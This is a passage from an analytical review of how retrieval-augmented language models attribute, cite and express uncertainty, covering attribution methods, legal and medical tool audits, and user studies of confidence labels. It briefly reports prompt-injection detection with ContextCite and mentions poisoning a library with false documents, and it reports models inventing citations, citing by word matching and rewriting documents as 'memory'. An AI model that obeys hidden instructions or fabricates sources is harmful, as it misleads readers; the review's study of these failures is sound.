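Here $P$ is the probability of the original answer, $b$ is a constant, and $v_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is in the input and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of removals low. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

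When the archive entry is always in the input, the odds on 1932 are 4 to 1 with at least one newspaper and 1 to 19 with neither. Adding a newspaper therefore multiplies the odds by 76 if the other is missing and leaves them unchanged if it is present. The average effect on the log-odds is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 76 \approx 2.17$, so each newspaper gets a score of about 2.17 and neither looks irrelevant. The scores still misrepresent the redundancy, because they imply that removing one newspaper while the other remains would divide the odds by about 9, when it would actually change nothing.

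Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it found influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama but poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also helped detect instructions that an attacker had hidden in the input. When the model obeyed them, the hidden text got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

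ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which some closed models don't provide. RAGE can work with answers alone. Both cost extra model calls, and neither checks whether an influential text supports the claim. An operator who also runs a support checker can combine the results:

| | The text supports the claim | The text doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it changes the answer** | The model probably used it correctly | The model probably misread it |
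| **Removing it changes nothing** | The model probably used its memory or a redundant text | The text probably had no part in the answer |

The false claim about Obama probably belongs in the top right cell. A search for supporting texts would find nothing reliable, but a removal test would lead an editor to the chapter title that the system misread.

### Citations for remembered answers

Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer. They suspect that models that cite while writing often do something similar, answering from memory and then looking for a document that seems to agree. If a model can already answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it cites a document that confirms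 this, the reader can't tell from the output whether the model took the answer from the document.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A phrase without context doesn't support anything, so the model shouldn't cite the altered passage for it.

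The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These shares appear to cover only cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The paper's abstract is misleading when it describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, because the figure comes from planted phrases in one of three conditions, not from ordinary citations. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The document that the model had originally cited was usually still in the input, so the model could have taken its answer from there and added a second citation because the words matched. A good support checker should also reject many of these citations, since a bare phrase doesn't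 support the claim. The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites by matching words, which is a serious fault, but it doesn't measure how often a model answers from memory and then cites a text that supports the answer.

Changing the fact in the documents would be a better test of whether the model got its answer from them. Wallat and colleagues suggest this test as a requirement for faithful citations but did not run it. If an operator changes "1932" to "1928" in both newspaper articles and the model still answers 1932 and cites them, it can't have gotten the year from those articles. The test can miss a model that normally relies on memory, because the model may follow the documents once they contradict its memory.

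#### Labelling what comes from memory

A model can also report where each part of its answer came from. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite, for each statement, either a word-for-word quotation from a document or a sentence from memory with a confidence figure. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It quoted a document that gave the place of signing as Maastricht in the Netherlands. No document named the Dutch capital, so the model supplied "Amsterdam" from memory with a confidence of 0.8.

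The labels are useful with a vetted library because the library's reliability applies only to the quotations. To set confidence targets for training, Shen and colleagues had the model write several passages from memory for each question and used the share that contained the right answer, so four passages out of five gave a target of 0.8. After training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.10 for its memory references on questions where it had both a useful document and relevant knowledge. Without training, but with two worked examples in the prompt, the same model had an ECE of 0.12, so training improved the confidence figures only slightly.

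It is harder to check whether the labels are right. A program can check that a quotation appears in the document, but there is no comparable check for a sentence labelled as memory. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the documents answered and the model couldn't answer unaided. If the model gave a "memory" that supported its answer to such a question, it had probably rewritten a document. The rate was about 5% to 15%, depending on the model and method. The trained 70-billion-parameter model did this about twice as often as the trained 8-billion-parameter one (10.5% compared with 5.4%). Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned to prefer convincing references and rewrote documents that weren't convincing enough.

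### When is a supporting text enough?

A reader who wants to know when the bridge opened may not care how the model got the year. A reliable text that supports the claim is good evidence for it, even if the model answered from memory. People judge each other's references in the same way. For example, a historian may remember a date and then look up a source for the footnote.

This reply works if the reader can understand the text, has reason to trust it on this point, and knows that the system also looked for contradictory texts. These conditions are easy to meet for a capital city or the date of a well-documented event. The reply works less well for legal and medical documents, where judging whether a text supports a claim may require expertise, as Wallat and colleagues note.

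It also fails if the system looks only for texts that agree with its answer. Suppose a library has ten independent documents on the bridge, each right 95% of the time, and the only possible answers are 1931 and 1932. If 1932 is wrong, a document chosen without regard to its content will support it 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten will support it is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. A supporting text multiplies the odds on 1932 by 19 if the system picked the document before checking its answer, but by only about 2.5 if it searched all ten for one that agreed. Showing the reader the contradicting documents solves this problem and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

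An operator more often needs to know what the model used to produce its answer, and a text that supports the answer isn't enough to show this. If the model remembers the wrong year, correcting the error in a newspaper article or removing an unreliable source won't fix its answer. A good test result on questions that the model could answer from memory also won't show how well it will do on new documents.

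### Putting conflicting passages into words

Knowing which texts a model used doesn't explain why its answer is uncertain. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that tries to explain this uncertainty in ordinary sentences. CLUE gives a model a claim and two pieces of evidence and asks whether the claim is supported, refuted or neutral. In the bridge example, the claim could be that the bridge opened in 1932, and the evidence could be a newspaper article and the archive entry.

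1. **Measuring the doubt.** CLUE computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, where 0 would be certainty and 1.10 an even split.
2. **Finding related phrases.** A model contains many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. CLUE picks the head in the last layer that matters most for the verdict and looks at how strongly it links words in the claim with words in the evidence, and words in one piece of evidence with words in the other. A clustering program groups strongly linked words into pairs of phrases, such as "opened in 1932" and "probably opened in 1931".
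3. **Labelling the pairs.** Another model, GPT-4o in the main tests, classifies each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. **Writing the explanation.** CLUE puts the three most important pairs into the prompt. The original model gives its verdict and then explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while the model writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the attention on words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the phrases, steering raises this to $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01) \approx 96\%$, which strongly pushes the model to write about them.

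#### Are the explanations faithful?

Sun and colleagues tested this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input, for instance changing "bridge" to "old bridge". They measured how much the entropy changed and checked whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention words that change the model's uncertainty more often than words that don't. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentions the word.

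The experiment used 600 examples each from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and DRUID, whose claims are closer to everyday fact-checking. The comparison method prompted the model to point out conflicting or supporting phrases without supplying any.

| Model | Dataset | Prompt only | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
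| OLMo 2 13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE did better in every case, but its correlations are very small. If the explanations mention half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.102 means those words changed the entropy by only about a fifth of a standard deviation more than the others. On HealthVer, the explanations were barely related to what affected the model's uncertainty.

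The test is also indirect, because it doesn't check whether the conflict named in the explanation caused the doubt. A removal test could check this. If the model attributes its doubt to the archive entry, removing that entry should lower the entropy. CLUE uses attention to choose phrases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found attention to be an unreliable guide to influence in one of their two models, although they averaged over all heads, while CLUE selects one.

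Even with steering, the explanations mentioned on average at most 44% of the pairs that CLUE had given the model.

#### What readers thought

Twelve people recruited online ranked explanations that Qwen wrote for 40 claims. For each claim, they compared one explanation from the prompt-only method with one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that a CLUE explanation came first 67% to 78% of the time and the prompt-only explanation 24% to 34%, and conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE.

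But two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time. CLUE's 67.8% for overall quality is no better than that. Its results for helpfulness (73.0%) and for avoiding redundancy (76.2%) are better than chance, but the margins are small given that there were twelve raters and their agreement was low to moderate. Sun and colleagues also report that both CLUE versions ranked above the prompt-only method.

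Even high ratings wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by CLUE's first author that includes the CLUE study, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. CLUE shows a mild version of this problem, since steering made the explanations more faithful but readers slightly preferred the overall quality of those written without it.

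CLUE needs access to the model's verdict scores and attention weights, so an operator can't use it with a commercial model that provides only text. The tests covered models of 9 to 14 billion parameters and at most three pieces of evidence at a time. CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict in the evidence, not uncertainty from missing evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, or conflicts between the documents and that knowledge.

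An operator who can't use CLUE can still show readers where the sources disagree, because a support checker can find the conflict from the texts alone. This disagreement explains why the claim is doubtful, however confident the model is. Liu and colleagues found that conflicting passages hardly changed the confidence their models stated, so a model's stated confidence can easily fail to reflect the disagreement.

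### Different kinds of doubt need different explanations

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives two different answers five times each. The semantic entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever the reason for the split. This table lists four possible reasons. The first three are the kinds of uncertainty that Goloburda and colleagues separated in their questions. The fourth can arise only when a system has several documents.

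| Reason for the split | Useful explanation | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | "No document in the library gives the year." | Search further or abstain |
| The question is ambiguous | "The bridge opened to walkers and to cars in different years." | Ask which opening the user means |
| Several answers are acceptable | "Either newspaper is a correct example of one that covered the opening." | Give one answer, or list them all |
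| The sources disagree | "The archive gives 1931 and two newspapers give 1932." | Show both years and weigh the sources |

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 methods of scoring uncertainty and found that none worked well across the three kinds of uncertainty they studied. On questions with a single right answer, the best method was semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning. It scored 0.644 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.379 when they mixed in questions with several acceptable answers and questions with a missing detail. A different method did best on the mixture, but scored only 0.426.

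Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because questions with several acceptable answers make a model look too unsure, while ambiguous questions make it look too confident. A higher threshold would accept more answers to questions where the variation is harmless, but also more answers to ambiguous questions that the model should have asked the user to clarify.

#### Diagnosing the cause from the answers

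The wording of the answers contains more information than the score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers varied a lot. A second model then read the answers and attributed the variation to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes named Robert Borden, adding that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July. The model knew the facts, but its answers varied because the question was ambiguous.

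To check the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and asked it ten more times. If ambiguity was the cause, the answers should now agree more. On AmbigQA, which has many ambiguous questions, the uncertainty of Llama 3 8B fell by 37% for questions diagnosed as ambiguous, 28% for those with both causes and 24% for those with a knowledge gap. This order is as expected, but clarification should help much less when the model lacks the fact. Clarifying a question may supply useful information, and some of the fall is probably due to chance, because they selected questions whose first ten answers varied unusually widely. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the falls were 27.7%, 23.8% and 23.7%, so the diagnosis made little difference.

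When the second model diagnosed a knowledge gap, it also named the missing fact. Nan and colleagues tested this on difficult physics and chemistry questions by searching the web for the missing fact and adding a passage about it to the input. On the physics questions where its answers had been uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%, and many of its remaining errors came from calculation or logic. The main results don't compare this method with an ordinary search on the question itself, so GPT-4o's gain may come partly from having any relevant passage. Still, when an explanation names a missing fact, an operator can check whether the library covers it.

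This method can't diagnose a question if the answers all agree. If the model always takes "opened" to mean "opened to cars", it will answer 1932 ten times, and the second model will never receive the question. A vetted library can still reveal the ambiguity if the archive entry mentions walkers and the articles mention cars.

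## What errors remain when the sources are good?

The system can give the wrong year for the bridge even if every document in its library has passed a careful review. The library may not contain the year, so the model supplies one from memory. The search may miss the entry that has the year, perhaps because the entry uses an old name for the bridge or because the query was poor, as in many of the failures that Kale sorted. The search may find an entry that is out of date because the archive has corrected its catalogue since the operator copied it. A journal may likewise retract an article after it enters the library. The model may also misread the right entry and give the year when building started. Or the entry may be accurate but describe a bridge of the same name in another town.

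A support score detects only some of these errors.

| What went wrong | Support score of the wrong claim | What else could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The library has no answer | Low | A test of whether the retrieved text can answer the question |
| The search missed the answer | Low | A second search with different wording |
| The passage is outdated or retracted | High | Its date, and lists of corrections and retractions |
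| The model misread the passage | Low | A person reading the passage |
| The passage applies to another case | High or low | The place, period and subject that the passage covers |

An operator can't tell from a low score whether to add documents or improve the search. Support checkers also miss some misread passages. If the claim is only "the bridge opened in 1932", a passage about another bridge that opened that year will score highly, but it won't if the claim and the passage name different towns.

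### Can the retrieved text answer the question?

A system can check whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question before the model writes anything. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

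This test needs only the question and the text, whereas a support checker also needs an answer. Sufficient text can still be wrong. For example, a newspaper article that gives 1932 is sufficient for the bridge question even if the bridge opened in 1931. Text that contradicts itself is insufficient, so the archive entry and the newspaper articles together would fail the test unless something in them resolved the conflict.

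Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions and texts by hand and then had models label them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of the human labels. With so few cases, its long-run accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. FLAMe, a smaller model, matched 87.8%.

The next table shows how five models answered these questions. The text was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

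| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Right, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The models abstained on at least half of the questions they had no basis for answering, but gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of them. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

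Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient can discard many right answers. On three larger question sets, GPT-4o answered between 44% and 61% of questions correctly despite insufficient text. Sometimes it had learned the answer in training, sometimes it had a good chance of guessing correctly (as with yes-or-no questions), and sometimes it could combine one fact from the text with what it had learned. An operator with a vetted library might accept losing these answers, because readers can't check them against the library.

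Joren and colleagues propose combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. A simple formula, fitted to past answers, uses both to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and the system abstains if that risk is above a chosen limit. They compared this with using confidence alone, with both methods answering the same share of questions. The combination improved accuracy among the answered questions by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions, and by over 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label made no difference.

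Joren and colleagues tried to train a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters to abstain when the text it was given was insufficient. They used 2,000 Musique questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient text. On new questions, the trained model abstained less often than before (2.2% compared with 11.8%), and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

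All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may abstain more reliably, but there is some evidence against assuming so. Jenkins and Cardei's 2026 system never abstained when its search found no evidence. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, for example, invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

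### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were quick to add language models to their large, carefully edited libraries. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* on three commercial products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams. Others were about overturned cases or the rules of a particular court, or were based on a false premise.

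An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a library. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

In an early trial, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different, still valid case that described the *Casey* standard, so a support checker would probably have accepted the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should also test whether an authority applies to the right jurisdiction, date and court.

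#### What newer tests show

These results are more than two years old, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly. The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer tools from the same two companies, but on a different task. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a US state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key was a survey that attorneys at the Department of Labor spend six months compiling. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop.

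| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing rules it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The commercial results are even weaker than they look. The paper's error counts imply that only about 40% of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 60%. However, Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. Lexis+ AI's answers were also unstable. When Afane and colleagues asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

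STARA's mistakes include examples of every error in the list at the start of this section:

- **No answer in the library.** Some states allow part-time work searches through regulations, and STARA searched only statutes.
- **A missed passage.** A keyword filter removed some relevant provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them.
- **An outdated passage.** Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method.
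- **A misread passage.** STARA took a Michigan law about sharing information with the food stamp programme as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits.
- **A passage for another case.** Twice, it cited a law from the wrong state.

The attorneys' survey had gaps too. STARA reported 181 rules that the survey didn't list, and Afane and colleagues found that 135 of them were real. Counting these as correct raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They didn't check the commercial tools' answers as fully, so the 92% isn't comparable with those tools' scores. In a sample covering three question types, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were real rules. At that rate, a full check would probably add no more than about four points to Westlaw's accuracy.

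Any vetted library can include documents with omissions, because reviewers normally check what a document contains and can easily overlook what it leaves out. A system that treats a rule's absence from a survey as evidence that a state has no such rule will repeat the survey's omissions.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found a more favourable result when it compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions. The four products scored within four points of each other and matched or beat the lawyers, according to LawNext (2025). The specialised products therefore showed little visible advantage over ChatGPT. But the market leaders were absent (*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*), so the results don't cover Lexis or Westlaw. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research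 Eval* (2025). If vendors can withhold poor results, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole.

Errors keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 from 2026. These counts don't measure an error rate, because lawyers' use of these tools has also grown. Most of the earlier incidents involved general chatbots, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

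### Medical questions

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, examined each step of a medical question-answering system separately. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without 16 passages from a collection that included PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

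The search was the weakest step. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were relevant. Together, the passages supported only a third of the statements a good answer needed. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages and Llama just over a quarter, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

The experts marked a passage as relevant only if it supported at least one of the essential statements in the reference answer. A passage marked as irrelevant could still support a side remark in the model's answer, so not all of these citations were wrong.

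With the passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These drops are 12 and 2 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual. There is no sign that retrieval helped, but the evidence that it did harm isn't convincing.

The models also cited sources that weren't among the retrieved passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues couldn't find 77% of Llama's extra references anywhere, so nearly three in ten of all its references may not exist. An operator can prevent this with a simple program that rejects any citation to a document the search didn't return.

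Some of the other problems can be fixed too. Kim and colleagues trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query, since that answer often contains better search terms than the question. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, Llama scored 67.2% without passages, 66.0% with 16 passages from an ordinary search, and 76.2% with both changes. The largest gain in the paper was 12 points, for Llama on another exam set, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already gave 9 of those points. GPT-4o improved on the two hardest of the five sets but not on the three where it already scored well.

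### Compared with answers from the open web

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw on the web rather than a vetted library. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of the claims with the pages their overviews cited.

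It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another said the ticket company AXS sold tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its cited pages mentioned this, though it may still have been true.

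The 11.0% is therefore the rate of unsupported claims, not false ones, and part of it comes from the method. The researchers didn't collect posts from sites such as YouTube and Facebook. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The splitting step missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, and nobody knows whether those had better or worse support.

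The tests count different things, so the difference between 11% and the legal tools' 17% to 33% doesn't show that the open web does better.

| Test | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement or a citation that doesn't back it up | 17–33% of answers |
| Afane and colleagues | A "yes" or "no" that differs from the survey | 36–42% of answers by commercial tools |
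| Kim and colleagues | Any false statement in the answer | 38% of GPT-4o's answers with passages |
| Xu and colleagues | A claim without support in the cited pages | 11% of claims |

An average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Even this figure isn't comparable with the legal results, because half the searches were about sports, while many of the legal questions were meant to be hard. None of these studies compared answers based on a vetted library with answers to the same questions based on the open web, scored in the same way. That would be the most useful comparison for an operator deciding whether to build a library.

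Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of a model's sources was largely independent of the share of its claims that those sources supported. Better sources may make the supported claims more likely to be true, but they don't seem to stop the model from adding claims that the sources don't support.

Audits can also leave out much of what readers see. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical AI Overviews containing 24,060 statements, but could score only 12,175 of them against a cited source. The rest either had no citation or cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't recover, with no support in any page they could. The unsupported statements included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

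An earlier audit tested whether AI search tools could identify a source. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search returned each original in its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools often guessed instead of declining, invented links, and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accurate citations. The audit counted wrong identifications and links, so it doesn't show how often the tools misstated what an article contained.

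### How strict should the vetting be?

A stricter rule for admitting documents makes the library more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered. Ask Practical Law AI is the clearest case in the legal tests. It searched only guidance that more than 650 lawyers had created and edited, and it gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions, meaning it refused, missed the point or cited nothing.

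Even with trustworthy sources, more than four in ten of this tool's complete answers contained a hallucination, because it hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, as every tool did, and gave complete answers to fewer than 40%. The share for Lexis+ AI, which searched a much larger library, was about two in ten. The size of the library may not be the cause, since the tools differ in other ways, and a collection of practical guidance is a poor place to look up who wrote a particular court opinion.

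A small calculation shows why strict vetting can backfire. Suppose users ask 100 questions. A strict library covers 50 of them, and its documents are right 98% of the time. A broad library covers 90, and its documents are right 90% of the time. The model reads every document correctly. When the library has no answer, the model either always abstains or behaves roughly as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with insufficient text, answering wrongly 40% of the time, answering correctly 10% of the time and abstaining 50% of the time.

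| Library | When the answer is missing | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Always abstains | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Broad | Always abstains | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Strict | Often guesses | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Broad | Often guesses | 82 | 13 | 5 |

If the model always abstains when it should, the broad library adds 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A hospital might reject that tradeoff, but a travel site would probably accept it. If the model often guesses instead of abstaining, the strict library produces more wrong answers than the broad one, because it leaves more questions for the model to guess at. An operator should therefore test how well the system abstains before removing documents from the library.

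Strict vetting can also hide disagreement. In the earlier calculation, excluding the two independent newspapers would raise the probability that the bridge opened in 1931 from 0.54 to 0.95, even though the newspapers may be right. The same can happen in medicine if a library contains only one country's guideline and another country's experts recommend something else. Each answer would have full support in the library, and the reader would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

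A library is also only as safe as its latest update, since someone may deliberately insert false documents after the first review.

Operators could have a system answer only from strictly vetted documents but search a broader collection for disagreement and missing answers. Afane and colleagues' results suggest that the broader search would be useful, because an automated search of the statutes found 135 rules that expert reviewers had missed. For the bridge, the system would answer 1931 from the archive and add that two newspapers outside the vetted library give 1932.

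## Do confidence figures and citations help readers judge answers?

Suppose a system answers that a bridge opened in 1931, puts the probability at 83% and links to an archive entry. The reader still has to decide whether to accept the year. The figure and the link help if they lead readers to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. If they only make readers trust every answer more, they do harm whenever an answer is wrong.

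This table shows invented results for 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| A display that raises trust in everything | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| A display that separates right from wrong | 72 | 6 | 86 |

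The display that raises readers' trust in every answer, right or wrong, increases the number of correct decisions only because most answers are right. Readers would make even more correct decisions, 80, if they accepted every answer without reading it. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* defines two measures. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Closing the calibration gap helps only if the model's confidence is accurate.

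### What readers make of a confidence label

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants lived in the United States and already used AI chatbots. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the probability that the answer is right. Others took it as the share of the answer that is accurate, or the share that comes from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader could therefore think "83%" describes how well the source supports the answer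 when the operator meant how likely the answer is to be true.

About 95% of the 1,000 people surveyed said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. People mostly checked by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources, and rarely asked it how confident it was. But 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

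#### The experiment

Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. Half the screenshots showed a wrong answer. One told people to water the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

Warren and colleagues showed some participants only the answer. Others also saw a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so following the label couldn't help participants judge the answer.

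On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. Each person rated a single answer, so differences in how generously people rate blur the comparison. Among people who saw some sign of confidence, the average was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low, so a label that contained no information about the answer changed ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

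People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed a confidence label or source icons than when it showed a percentage, but their trust ratings were often no different from those with no display. None of the confidence displays significantly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment couldn't show whether accurate labels would help, because the labels were random. It also couldn't show whether sources help people check an answer, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the links. Still, people's judgments moved in the direction of the labels, so well-calibrated labels would probably help a little.

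#### After people learned the truth

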